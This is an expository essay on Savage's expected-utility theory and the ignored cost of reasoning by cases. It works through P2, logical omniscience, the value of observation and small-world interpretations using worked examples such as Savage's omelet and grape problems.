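# The cost of considering cases in Savage's expected-utility theory

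## Savage's theory and reasoning by cases

Subjective expected-utility theory is an account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who conforms to it ranks acts by what they would yield in each possible state of the world, weighting each state by how probable the agent thinks it is. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972). To apply the theory, an agent reasons by cases, working out what an act would be worth if a proposition were true and what it would be worth if the proposition were false, and then combining the two answers. This reasoning takes effort, which the theory leaves out. Whether Savage's postulates really assume that the effort does not reduce utility, and how that assumption affects his formula, depends on exactly what the postulates are.

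Savage's one predecessor in this line of work was the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to infer a person's degrees of belief, and the values he sets on outcomes, from his choices. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, describe Savage's system as the next of its kind and as radically different in design, because it puts the states of the world and the things that may happen to the agent in separate sets.

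### States, acts and consequences

A state is a description of whatever the agent is uncertain about, with nothing relevant left out. An event is a set of states. If the agent is unsure which of a dozen eggs are rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the event that exactly one egg is rotten contains twelve of them. A partition divides the states into non-overlapping events that together cover every state. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and Savage includes money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God.

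An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In Savage's example, a man offers to finish an omelet after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and he must either use it or waste it. He has three options.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, and five good eggs destroyed |
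| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act, and two rows with the same entries would be the same act. The format can also represent complications that at first seem to fall outside it. If the man does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, there are four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. A chain of decisions can be represented as a single choice of plan. If he wonders what to do about breakfast if the omelet fails, "break it into the bowl" splits into several acts, one of which is to break it into the bowl and have toast if the omelet is ruined.

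Savage counts every function from states to consequences as an act, including those that nobody could carry out, and his theory describes preferences over all of them. With two states and the six consequences in the table, there are 6² = 36 acts, but only three are open to the man in the kitchen. One of the other 33 would give him a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten.

### The sure-thing principle and P2

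A businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant. He concludes that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he buys, although he does not know who will win. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that "finds such ready acceptance", except perhaps the assumption that preferences form an ordering.

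He called it the sure-thing principle and stated it in two parts. If a person would not prefer f to g knowing that an event B holds, and would not prefer f to g knowing that B does not hold, then he does not prefer f to g. And if, besides, he would definitely prefer g in one of the two cases, and does not regard that case as virtually impossible, then he definitely prefers g. (The businessman's purchase must not itself influence the election. In Savage's format it cannot, since the states are the same whichever act he chooses.)

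Savage declined to make this principle a postulate because it refers to what a person knows and what he regards as possible, and the theory contains neither notion. Adding them would have required further postulates to govern them. Instead, he looked for a way to express "g is better than f if B holds" using only preferences between acts.

Savage defines preference given B by changing the two acts outside B. If B holds, what the acts would have yielded in other states should make no difference. He therefore alters both acts so that they agree outside B, and considers which altered act the agent prefers. Any reason for that preference must lie inside B, because the altered acts differ only there. But there are many ways to make two acts agree outside B, and the method defines a preference given B only if all of them lead to the same preference. His second postulate, P2, is the assumption that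 they do.

In symbols, let f ≼ g mean that the agent does not prefer f to g, and f ≺ g that he prefers g. Write "(f on B, h off B)" for the act that yields what f yields in the states of B and what h yields in all the others. Then for all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event B:

(f on B, h off B) ≼ (g on B, h off B) if and only if (f on B, h′ off B) ≼ (g on B, h′ off B).

Under P2, preference between two acts does not depend on their consequences in states where they agree. Suppose two free tickets each pay $10 if the Democrat wins. If the Republican wins, the first gives its holder a bicycle and the second a suitcase. Someone who prefers the first ticket must still prefer it if both tickets instead pay $1,000, or nothing, when the Democrat wins. P2 therefore lets Savage define "f ≼ g given B" as the preference between f and g after they are altered to agree outside B, without using the word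 "knowing".

Many writers call P2 the sure-thing principle, which is slightly imprecise. Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, shows that P2 is strictly stronger than the principle Savage set out to express. The extra content may come from Savage's added requirement that preferences given an event not depend on anything outside it, whereas the businessman's rule takes those preferences as given. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, find that P2 and a later postulate, P3, each amount to a dominance condition (roughly, a rule that an act at least as good case by case is at least as good outright), and that the two strengthen the same basic condition in different ways. On their analysis, P2 and P3 together can reasonably be considered the formal version of the businessman's reasoning.

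The most important result for reasoning by cases is Theorem 2, a consequence of P2 that Savage lists in the same section of the book. Let B₁, …, Bₙ be a finite partition of an event B. If f ≼ g given each of the Bᵢ, then f ≼ g given B; if also f ≺ g given at least one of them, then f ≺ g given B. When B is the set of all states, "given B" can be dropped, so an unconditional preference follows from the preferences in each case.

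The proof changes f into g one event at a time. It first replaces f's outcomes on B₁ with g's. The new act differs from f only on B₁, and f ≼ g given B₁, so the agent does not prefer f to the new act. The proof then makes the same replacement on B₂, B₃, and so on, until after n replacements the act is g. At each step the agent does not prefer the old act to the new one, so by transitivity the agent does not prefer f to g. The businessman's argument is the case n = 2.

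### The other postulates and the formula

Savage has seven postulates. The names in the second column are his own, slightly shortened.

| Postulate | Name | Content |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Simple ordering | The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive. |
| P2 | Conditional preference well defined | Preference between two acts ignores the states where they agree. |
| P3 | Conditional preference does not affect consequences | The order of two consequences is the same given any event that the agent does not regard as virtually impossible. |
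| P4 | Qualitative probability well defined | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. |
| P5 | Some definite preference | The agent prefers at least one consequence to another. |
| P6 | Partition into tiny events | The states divide into finitely many events so small that a change on any one of them leaves a given strict preference standing. |
| P7 | Strong form of the sure-thing principle | If the agent does not prefer f to any consequence that g might yield, he does not prefer f to g; and likewise with the preferences reversed. |

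Whether P3 holds depends on how consequences are described. A man on his way to a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. He prefers the bathing suit until he learns that the picnic will not be near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket are consequences, he violates P3. Savage replies that buying either one is an act. The consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and his preferences among these do not change with the news. P3 therefore holds if consequences are described fully enough.

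Savage uses P4 to derive probability from choices. For example, a man has two unbroken eggs, one brown and one white, and wins a dollar if the one he names is good. If he names the brown egg, Savage takes this to mean that he thinks the brown egg is more likely to be good than the white one. This interpretation makes sense only if his choice doesn't depend on the size or nature of the prize, and P4 requires that it doesn't.

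Savage uses these postulates to prove a representation theorem, which shows that preferences obeying the postulates can be described as maximising some formula. The comparisons between bets, together with P6, determine exactly one probability P. To define utilities, we give a bad consequence utility 0 and a better one utility 1. For any consequence between them, there is exactly one probability ρ at which the agent is indifferent between having that consequence for certain and a gamble that yields the better one with probability ρ and the bad one otherwise. This ρ is the consequence's utility. Only the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

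If an act f yields the consequence fᵢ throughout the event Bᵢ of a finite partition, its expected utility is

U(f) = P(B₁)u(f₁) + P(B₂)u(f₂) + … + P(Bₙ)u(fₙ) = Σ P(Bᵢ)u(fᵢ),

and f ≼ g exactly when U(f) ≤ U(g). The first six postulates suffice for acts with finitely many consequences, and P7 extends the result to the rest. (Savage at first left room for unbounded utilities. He and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered, to Savage's surprise, that the seven postulates exclude them.)

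The theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences. Someone who has never multiplied a probability by a utility could satisfy every postulate, and the formula would still describe his preferences. But Savage wanted people to use the theory. He compared it to logic, as a way to check his own decisions for consistency and, where possible, "to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones".

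The table below illustrates this with the omelet example. The first two columns give invented utilities, and the last two give the expected utility of each act if the probability that the egg is good is 0.8 and if it is 0.9.

| Act | Good | Rotten | U at 0.8 | U at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Break it into a saucer | 9 | 7 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Throw it away | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

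If the probability that the egg is good is 0.8, for instance, breaking it into the saucer has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, which makes it the best act. Breaking the egg into the bowl is best when the probability is above 7/8, and throwing it away unopened is best when the probability is below 1/3.

Theorem 2 does not help him here, since no single act is best in both columns. The saucer is best in neither, because the bowl is better if the egg is good and throwing the egg away is better if it is rotten. Yet the saucer is the right choice over a wide range of probabilities, which he could not have learned from a list of the best act in each case. When different acts are best in different cases, the agent needs to know how much each act is worth in each case and how probable the cases are.

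### Case analysis and observation

From here on, case analysis means working out, for each event of a partition, what the available acts are worth, or which of them is best, if that event holds. Observation means finding out which event of the partition is true. The businessman carried out a case analysis but made no observation, so when he signed the contract he knew no more about the election than he did before the analysis.

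Savage shows that the question "what would I do if I learned that B?" need not be about learning, although it sounds as if it is. Suppose an agent will find out whether B holds and must then choose between f and g. Without reference to time, his problem is a single choice among four plans: f in either case, g in either case, f if B holds and g if it does not, or the reverse. A best plan can have g on B exactly when f ≼ g given B. So before learning anything, he can settle what to do if B holds.

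A second example of Savage's puts numbers on the difference. A shopper sees grapes in a grocery store and does not know whether they are poor, fair or excellent. He gives these qualities probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and he may buy up to three pounds. Savage assigns these utilities:

| Pounds bought | Poor | Fair | Excellent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
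| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | 6 | −1 |

Without further information, the shopper should buy one pound, which is worth 1. If he could see the quality directly, he would buy none of the poor grapes, one pound of the fair or three pounds of the excellent, and his prospects before looking would be worth ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 6 = 2. With a less reliable observation, the value is in between. Savage imagines that the grocer lets the shopper eat a few grapes, or that the shopper asks the woman beside him how they look. With the probabilities Savage chose for such evidence, the value rises from 1 to about 1.26. It can never fall below 1, because the shopper can ignore what he learns.

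The gain from 1 to 2 is the value of an observation. Filling in the twelve utilities in the table is case analysis, and the shopper learns nothing about the quality of the grapes from it. He still needs it to see that one pound is the right amount, or to know beforehand what a taste would be worth to him. If he instead tastes first and finds out for certain that the grapes are excellent before filling in the table, he needs only one column, so observation replaces most of the case analysis.

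In Savage's omelet problem, one of the acts includes an observation. The man breaks the egg into a saucer, looks at it, and then adds it to the others or throws it away. This leaves him with a saucer to wash, which Savage's table includes among the consequences.

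## Where the postulates leave no room for the cost

Savage's omelet table has no entry for the minutes the man spends comparing his three options. Savage's seven postulates are conditions on a single relation, "f is not preferred to g", and apart from that relation they involve only acts, events and consequences. If two people reach the same ranking that satisfies all seven, one instantly and the other after years of exhausting work, the theory describes them in the same way. The postulates require a finished ranking of acts and have no term for the effort of producing it, so strictly speaking they do not assume that case analysis is effortless.

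The assumption that consideration has no cost enters when someone uses the ranking to guide a choice. Savage admits this when he introduces P4, the postulate that the size of a prize does not affect which event a person would rather bet on. Someone guessing which of two eggs is good might name one egg when the prize is a penny and the other when it is a dollar, because a penny is not worth careful thought. Savage thought it best to handle such reversals by "deliberately pretending that consideration costs the person nothing", which he said was far from the truth in complicated situations. He added that it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act the person must decide on. He had not explored this idea carefully, but he suspected it would lead to an endless regress.

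### What P1 and P2 require

An agent needs only a small part of the ranking to make a choice. The man in the kitchen only has to know which of his three acts is best. But P1 requires him to rank every act, including the altered acts Savage uses to define preference given an event, which are usually not available. P2 also holds for every event B, whether or not the agent has any reason to think about it.

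In Savage's example of the dozen eggs, each additional egg doubles the number of states, and each additional state doubles the number of events, since an event may either include that state or leave it out.

| Eggs | States | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, about 10¹²³³ |

Each event has a ticket that pays a dollar if the event holds and nothing otherwise. These tickets are acts, so P1 requires the agent to rank all 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ of them, and that number has 1,234 digits. If we allow the six consequences of the omelet table instead of two, the number of acts has more than 3,000 digits.

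These counts overstate the work, because a short rule can describe an enormous ranking. Suppose an agent thinks that each egg has a probability of 0.1 of being rotten, whatever the condition of the others. This fixes the probability of every one of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ events. For example, the probability that exactly one egg is rotten is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.38, which he can calculate without going through 4,096 states. But until he does the calculation, he may not know whether he would rather bet on exactly one rotten egg or on none (0.9¹², or about 0.28). He may therefore not yet have the preference or indifference between the two bets that P1 requires.

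Our agent doesn't count as indifferent in the meantime, at least by a test that Savage suggests, though he doesn't think it perfect. If a small bonus is added to one of the acts, a person who is really indifferent will choose that act. Our agent may hesitate as much as before, because an extra cent on one ticket doesn't help him judge which event is more probable. Savage considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, which would allow the theory to express indecision. He conjectured that this would be "a blind alley", in which the theory would lose much of its power for little gain in realism, though he said that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter.

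The ranking also has no date, since Savage's theory makes no formal reference to time. Suppose an agent is undecided between f and g at nine o'clock, does an hour of arithmetic, and prefers f at ten. Describing him requires one preference relation for nine o'clock and another for ten, but the postulates contain no rule for how thinking turns the first into the second. The theory can handle learning because whatever the agent might observe corresponds to an event, and he can have preferences given that event before he observes anything. An hour of arithmetic does not correspond to an event, as the example of the digits of π will show.

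### P6 and fine partitions

P6 requires the agent's preferences to be precise as well as complete. Suppose he prefers act h to act g, and let f be any consequence, however good or bad. According to P6, he can divide the states into finitely many events such that, if either act is changed to yield f on any one of those events, he still prefers h to g.

For example, suppose he prefers $20 to $10, and let f be the loss of his house. He imagines tossing a coin n times, which divides the states into 2ⁿ events, one for each sequence of heads and tails. If he takes the $20, he will lose his house when one particular sequence comes up. With a fair coin and ten tosses, the risk is 1 in 1,024, and he would presumably rather have the $10. With forty tosses, it is less than one in a trillion. P6 requires that, whatever f is, some number of tosses be enough for him to prefer the $20. Savage defends the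 postulate with a similar argument about bets. If you would rather bet on C than on B, he says, you could choose a coin, not necessarily a fair one, and a number of tosses such that you would still rather bet on C than on "B or this particular sequence".

P6 cannot hold if there are only finitely many states. One of them would then be the least probable of those the agent does not regard as virtually impossible. He would prefer a ticket that pays a dollar in that state to a ticket that never pays. But however he divides the states, at least one of the resulting events is at least as probable as that state. If we change the second ticket to pay a dollar on that event, it becomes at least as good as the first, so he no longer prefers the first. The 4,096 states of the dozen eggs are therefore not enough for P6. The agent must add something he can divide without end, such as a coin he can keep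 tossing. Likewise, each column of the omelet table must stand for an event, and at least one of these events must contain infinitely many states.

Savage needs such fine partitions to get from "more probable than" to exact numbers. Suppose an agent regards a coin as fair. Ten tosses give him 1,024 equally probable sequences, and he can measure the probability of any event B by comparing it with sets of these sequences. He first asks whether B is more probable than a set of 512 of them. If it is, he tries 768, and if it is not, he tries 256. Each comparison halves the range that remains. If his probability for B is 0.6, the comparisons go like this:

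| Comparison | Sequences in the set | Is B more probable? | Remaining range, in 1,024ths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | yes | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | no | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | no | 512 to 640 |
| 4 | 576 | yes | 576 to 640 |
| 5 | 608 | yes | 608 to 640 |
| 6 | 624 | no | 608 to 624 |
| 7 | 616 | no | 608 to 616 |
| 8 | 612 | yes | 612 to 616 |
| 9 | 614 | yes | 614 to 616 |
| 10 | 615 | no | 614 to 615 |

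Ten comparisons narrow the probability to a range of width 1/1,024, between about 0.5996 and 0.6006. Ten more tosses and comparisons would narrow it to a width of about one in a million, and the postulates guarantee that the agent can always narrow the range further.

The number of comparisons is small, but the last few are very hard to make. Few people could say whether they find it more probable that the next president will be a Democrat than that one of 614 sequences out of 1,024 will occur, but less probable than that one of 615 will. Savage's postulates imply that he can determine this probability to any degree of accuracy, and he thought it "manifest" that he could not. He did not think he could excuse this by pointing out that geometry and relativity are inexact too, because those theories make predictions about the world, whereas his is a code of consistency for the person who applies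 it.

With the election, the difficulty is that the agent has no opinion precise enough to answer the question. In other cases he has a perfectly definite opinion and is held up by the arithmetic. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, describe a statistician who considers a point chosen at random inside a circle. She wants to know the probability that it falls in a square whose corners lie on the circle. If the radius is r, the square has area 2r² and the circle πr², so her probability is 2/π. But she remembers π only as far as 3.14159, which gives her the first four decimals of her own probability, 0.6366, and tells her that the fifth is either 1 or 2. Someone now offers her a bet on the square at odds of 0.63662 to 0.36338. She cannot say whether the bet is favourable, fair or unfavourable. (It is very slightly unfavourable, since 2/π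 is 0.6366198 to seven decimals.)

### Logical omniscience and the digits of π

Two descriptions that hold in exactly the same states describe the same event. In the example of the dozen eggs, the number of good eggs times the number of rotten ones is 35 exactly when five or seven eggs are rotten, since 5 and 7 are the only two numbers that add up to 12 and multiply to 35. Both descriptions hold in the same 1,584 of the 4,096 states. A ticket that pays if the product is 35 is therefore the same act as a ticket that pays if five or seven eggs are rotten. Someone who has not noticed the connection might pay more for the second ticket, but the theory cannot represent this mistake, because in the theory there is only one ticket.

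Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for knowing every logical and mathematical consequence of what one knows. In an early footnote in his book, Savage warns that it is a substantial assumption that a person behaves logically. Such a person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions", meaning those that can be proved or disproved. Savage concluded that the mathematician George Pólya's attempt at a theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures could not fully succeed, at least not as a truly formal theory. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, on whose work Savage drew heavily, was more hopeful. Later in the book, Savage remarks that anyone who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply could give the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand and would have no need to study mathematics.

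The same assumption matters in much smaller problems. Savage imagines someone who thinks about five tosses of a coin and considers all 32 possible sequences equally probable. He also considers it more probable that he will get four or five heads than that the first two tosses will both be heads. Each judgement may look reasonable by itself, but they are inconsistent. Six of the 32 sequences contain four or five heads, and eight begin with two heads. Until he counts the sequences, his preferences among bets violate the postulates. Savage's main use for the theory was to catch such inconsistencies, and he says of logic that it detects them "with sufficient trouble". So even his own use of the postulates takes the kind of work that they leave out. (Once the man has found the inconsistency, the theory doesn't tell him which judgement to give up.)

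Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*, returned to the problem with the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Seidenfeld and colleagues quote the passage at the start of their discussion. Savage says that a person who has to risk money on such a digit must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. He thought some departures from the theory "even laudable". He asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking, or would that entail paradox". He was inclined to believe that it would entail paradox, but could not demonstrate this. He also left open the possibility that the remedy lies in how people try to use the theory rather than in changing it.

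An early digit of π shows why the postulates have this consequence. The sixth decimal is 2 in every state, so a ticket that pays $10 if it is 2 is the same act as $10 for certain. A person who has forgotten the digit and reasons that it is equally likely to be any of the ten will pay about $1 for the ticket. But he would not accept $1 in exchange for a certain $10, so he is giving the same act two different values.

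Seidenfeld and colleagues reach the same conclusion through a betting game of de Finetti's. A bookie announces a price for a quantity, and a gambler may buy or sell as much of it as he likes at that price. Suppose the quantity is the sixth decimal of π in dollars, and the bookie announces $4.50, the average of the ten digits. The gambler sells him one unit. The bookie pays $4.50 and receives $2, because the digit is 2, so he loses $2.50 in every state. De Finetti calls prices incoherent if they expose the bookie to a sure loss, and here every price except $2 is incoherent.

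I don't think this shows that the bookie has been foolish, however.

To be sure of his profit, the gambler has to know the digit, or at least that it is below 4.5. If he had forgotten it too, he would not know whether to buy or sell.

One could instead use a separate state for each value that the digit could have. The person could then give each state a probability of 1/10 without violating any postulate, but nine of the ten states would be logically impossible. Savage includes the complete decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be uncertain about, but he calls the example "a little anomalous", since the person could in principle find out any digit by thinking hard enough. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who replied to Savage in 1967, pointed out that the difficulty is general rather than specific to π and argued that a formal theory could include mathematical uncertainty.

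Savage did account for the cost of observation. He takes the value of choosing after the observation and subtracts the expected cost of making it, which may consist of money, trouble or even someone's life. In the grocery, the shopper should taste the grapes if tasting costs him less than about 0.26 in utility, which is what it adds to his prospects. The same formula gives an odd result for calculation. An observation has value because its result differs from state to state, so the agent can fit his act to the result, but a calculation has the same result in every state. Savage calls an observation that can have only one result a null observation, and says that it amounts to observing nothing. Its value is zero, and negative after we subtract the cost. By this formula, no one should incur any cost to work out a digit of π, however large the bet, because the formula values acts as they would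 appear to someone who already knows the digit.

### Splitting an event

The expected-utility formula is a sum over the events of a partition, so it may look as if the number of cases could affect the total. It cannot. Suppose the man in the kitchen gives the sixth egg a probability of 0.8 of being good, and breaking a good egg into the bowl has a utility of 10. This case contributes 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the expected utility. Now he divides it in two: the egg is good and came from the nearer farm (probability 0.5), or it is good and came from the farther one (0.3). The two cases contribute 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10, which is again 8. In general, if an event B consists of two non-overlapping events C and D, and the act yields the same consequence x in both, then

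P(C)u(x) + P(D)u(x) = P(B)u(x).

Savage proves more generally that the value of an act depends only on the probabilities of its consequences, not on which partition the agent uses. Thinking about the farms may help the man judge how likely the egg is to be good. But once he has his probability of 0.8, the formula gives the same answer however many cases he considered to reach it.

We therefore cannot simply subtract a fixed amount of utility for each case considered. At a probability of 0.8, breaking the egg into the saucer has an expected utility of 8.6. If we subtracted 0.1 per case, the same act would score 8.4 if the man used two cases and 8.2 if he used four, but P1 requires a ranking in which each act has one place. The deduction would have to depend on a property of the act that stays the same however the agent describes the act.

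### A charge for each payoff

One such feature is the number of different payoffs an act can yield, which is also the fewest cases needed to describe the act completely. Suppose there are three states, each with probability 1/3, and write an act as a list of its payoffs in each state. Let an act's score be its expected payoff minus 0.25 for each distinct payoff beyond the first. This rule is only an illustration, and real effort may well depend on other things.

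| Act | Expected payoff | Distinct payoffs | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6, 6) | 6.00 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 |
| (9, 4, 6) | 6.33 | 3 | 0.50 | 5.83 |
| (6, 6, 9) | 7.00 | 2 | 0.25 | 6.75 |
| (9, 4, 9) | 7.33 | 2 | 0.25 | 7.08 |

The agent prefers (6, 6, 6) to (9, 4, 6), and both acts pay 6 in the third state. If that shared payoff is raised to 9, the agent prefers (9, 4, 9) to (6, 6, 9). This reversal violates P2, which says that preference between two acts must not depend on their payoffs in states where they agree.

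Without the charge, the act that pays 9 and 4 in the first two states would be better by 1/3 in both comparisons. The charge reverses the first comparison because, with a shared payoff of 6, that act has three different payoffs and (6, 6, 6) has only one. With a shared payoff of 9, each act has two different payoffs. So the shared payoff affects the two acts' charges differently, even though it contributes equally to their expected payoffs.

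A smaller charge does not avoid the problem. Suppose the charge is k for each distinct payoff beyond the first, and replace the 4 in the example with a payoff x slightly above 3. The act (9, x, 6) then has a higher expected payoff than (6, 6, 6), by (x − 3)/3, but it carries an extra charge of 2k, so it scores lower whenever x is less than 3 + 6k. If both acts instead pay 9 in the third state, each has two distinct payoffs, so the charges cancel and the act with x scores higher. So for any positive k, P2 fails for some x above 3.

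When P2 fails, Savage's definition of preference given an event also fails. Suppose we want to know whether, given that the third state does not hold, the agent prefers 6 in both of the other states or 9 in one and 4 in the other. The answer depends on which payoff we write in the third state, so there is no single preference for a case analysis to identify. The rule can even rank an act lower when it has a higher payoff in every state. The act (6.1, 6.2, 6.3) has an expected payoff of 6.2 and a charge of 0.5, so it scores 5.7, while (6, 6, 6) scores 6. This does not settle whether someone who chose in this way would be irrational or would only be saving effort.

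A charge that is the same for every act leaves P2 intact, but it has no influence on what the man chooses. If he spends effort worth 0.5 on comparing his three options, he has spent it whichever one he picks. At a probability of 0.8, the scores of the bowl, the saucer and throwing the egg away fall from 8.0, 8.6 and 7.2 to 7.5, 8.1 and 6.7. Their order stays the same, as does every other preference.

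A charge can also differ between acts without violating P2 if it is a sum of separate amounts, each depending only on one state and on what the act yields there. In any state where two acts agree, they incur the same amount, which cancels when the acts are compared. The trouble of washing the saucer is a charge of this kind, so Savage could enter it in his table one state at a time. The charge for distinct payoffs is not, because whether a 9 in the third state adds a new payoff depends on the payoffs in the other two.

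## The view that the theory is meant for small problems

Since penalizing complicated acts can violate P2, one might keep the postulates unchanged but apply them only to problems small enough to think through with almost no effort. An agent would ignore most of what she is uncertain about, draw up a table as short as the one in Savage's omelet example, and obey the postulates when choosing among the acts in that table. Savage proposed something close to this in a passage about two proverbs.

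### "Look before you leap"

Savage treats a chain of decisions as one choice of plan, an approach he sums up in the proverb "Look before you leap". He also sees truth in the rival proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". One must look "in so far as the looking is not unreasonably time-consuming", but there are countless bridges that are impractical to cross in advance. At the extreme, looking before leaping would mean comparing all possible policies for the rest of one's life, in every detail and in every state of the world, and choosing one today. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is so far beyond human ability. He adds that we could not even plan a picnic or play chess this way, even if we cut down the states and acts as far as is reasonable.

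Savage nevertheless makes looking before leaping the subject of his book, because people who cross bridges when they come to them also look before they leap. They do so within a small world, a simplified set of states chosen for one decision. The man in the kitchen uses a small world when he considers only whether the sixth egg is good. His table has no columns for next year's price of eggs or for whether he will have guests tomorrow.

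This limits the effort of thinking without including it in the formula. But to know whether looking is "unreasonably" time-consuming, one has to compare the time it takes with what it is worth, and Savage does not say how.

### Whether Savage barred the theory from large worlds

The economist Ken Binmore (2017) reads the passage more strongly. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, he argues that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds and that economists who now apply it to everything have forgotten the restriction. He compares them to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole surface of the earth. The angles of a triangle in a field add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure, but a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around it from each other, has three right angles.

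According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is small if it is always feasible to consider the possible courses of events before deciding, and large if some of them cannot be dealt with until they arise. In Binmore's account of a small world, an agent, Alice, starts with gut feelings. She asks herself how probable she would find things after each possible course of events, notices that her answers conflict, and adjusts them until they are consistent. She has the probabilities in Savage's formula only after making these adjustments.

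For example, suppose Alice thinks a new shop has a 0.7 chance of succeeding, but she would say 0.6 if she knew the Republican would win the election and 0.5 if she knew the Democrat would. The first figure should lie between the other two, so she has to change at least one of them. The work grows quickly with the amount of news she considers. If she might receive ten pieces of yes-or-no news, each may be yes, no or not yet known, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations in which to consult her feelings. With twenty pieces there are about 3.5 billion. In a large world she could not list all the news she might receive. For example, Binmore says nobody would argue that Newton should have explored the possibility that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add.

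On this account, Alice does most of her case analysis before the theory applies to her. This is a plausible description of how people might come to satisfy the postulates, but as a reading of Savage it goes further than his text. Binmore says that Savage found it ridiculous to use the theory outside small worlds, but Savage applies the word "ridiculous" to planning a whole life in detail. Elsewhere he says that, in principle, taking the larger of two worlds does no harm. He objects to using a single all-inclusive world because the idea is vague and because small worlds are often simpler. In a later chapter he says that the idealisation of a person who makes only one decision in his whole life, how to live, has guided his entire argument.

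Savage does say that any claim his theory has to realism rests on the idea that isolated decisions work like this grand decision in miniature. His text therefore supports a limit on where people can use the postulates, but not the claim that the postulates hold only there. The practical advice is the same on both readings, but they differ about someone who violates P2 in a problem too large to think through. On Binmore's reading she need not have made a mistake, whereas on the reading that fits Savage's book better she has fallen short of an ideal, though she may have had good reason to.

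A "small" problem can be one that is completely described or one that people can fully analyse, and chess is small only in the first sense. Binmore counts any game as a small world almost by definition, presumably because its rules fix everything that can happen. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of his textbook on decision theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz cites Ernst Zermelo's 1913 proof that in chess either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Two ideal players would therefore agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move. Yet chess is one of Savage's examples of a problem that nobody can think through. Because even a completely described problem can take far too much effort to analyse, some later models of planning include a penalty for looking ahead.

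### How the postulates can save work

A defender of the theory can also point out that checking one's decisions against the postulates, as Savage did, takes less work than satisfying all of them. If he found that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he would feel as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and he says it is not hard to reverse one of the three preferences. This check involves three comparisons. It does not require him to rank the 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tickets on the dozen eggs. (Other inconsistencies, like the one about the five coin tosses, take more work to find.)

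P2 can shorten the work further, because it lets an agent ignore the states where two acts agree. Suppose a driver has ten yes-or-no uncertainties about a trip, which make 1,024 states. Two insurance policies have the same price and terms, except that if the car breaks down, the garage is closed and the trains are on strike, one provides a hire car and the other a hotel room. All three things happen in 128 of the states, so under P2 the driver can compare the policies in those states and ignore the other 896.

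She would lose this shortcut if we penalized each act for its number of distinct payoffs, as in the earlier example, because what the policies have in common could then reverse her preference. P2 therefore rules out one way of accounting for the effort of thinking, but it also saves her much of that effort.

It saves her more work the more easily she can tell where the acts agree. The driver can tell from the wording of the policies. With two investment strategies, finding the states in which they leave her equally rich might be most of the work. She must still compare the acts in the remaining states. This is easy if, like the businessman, she finds the same act better in every case, but Savage says such arguments settle a decision "all too seldom".

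### A standard for choices or a procedure for making them

Another defence is that expected-utility theory does not require anyone to calculate. Schwarz imagines someone walking to a shop to buy soap. At every step she could turn round, start running or work out 181 + 457 in her head, and each of these might have different long-term effects. Some writers take the theory to mean that she should keep comparing all these options. Schwarz replies that the theory specifies which acts a rational agent chooses, given her beliefs and desires, but not how she makes the choice.

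Calculating may even fail to maximize expected utility. Schwarz describes an agent who can turn left, turn right, or first sit down to calculate which turn is better and then make it. Suppose turning left is worth 10, turning right is worth 8, and calculating reduces the payoff by 1. If she calculates, she ends up turning left for a total of 9. By the standard of expected utility, she should turn left at once.

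Schwarz gives several replies to the question of how she can know this without calculating. The ideal agent is logically omniscient, so she has nothing to work out. If we start from preferences instead of probabilities and utilities, as Savage does, the theory becomes a set of constraints on choices, which real people might satisfy without computing anything. Habits, plans and rules of thumb may also be efficient ways of maximising expected utility. For example, someone who has decided to go to the shop and sees some value in sticking to her plans need not reconsider at every corner.

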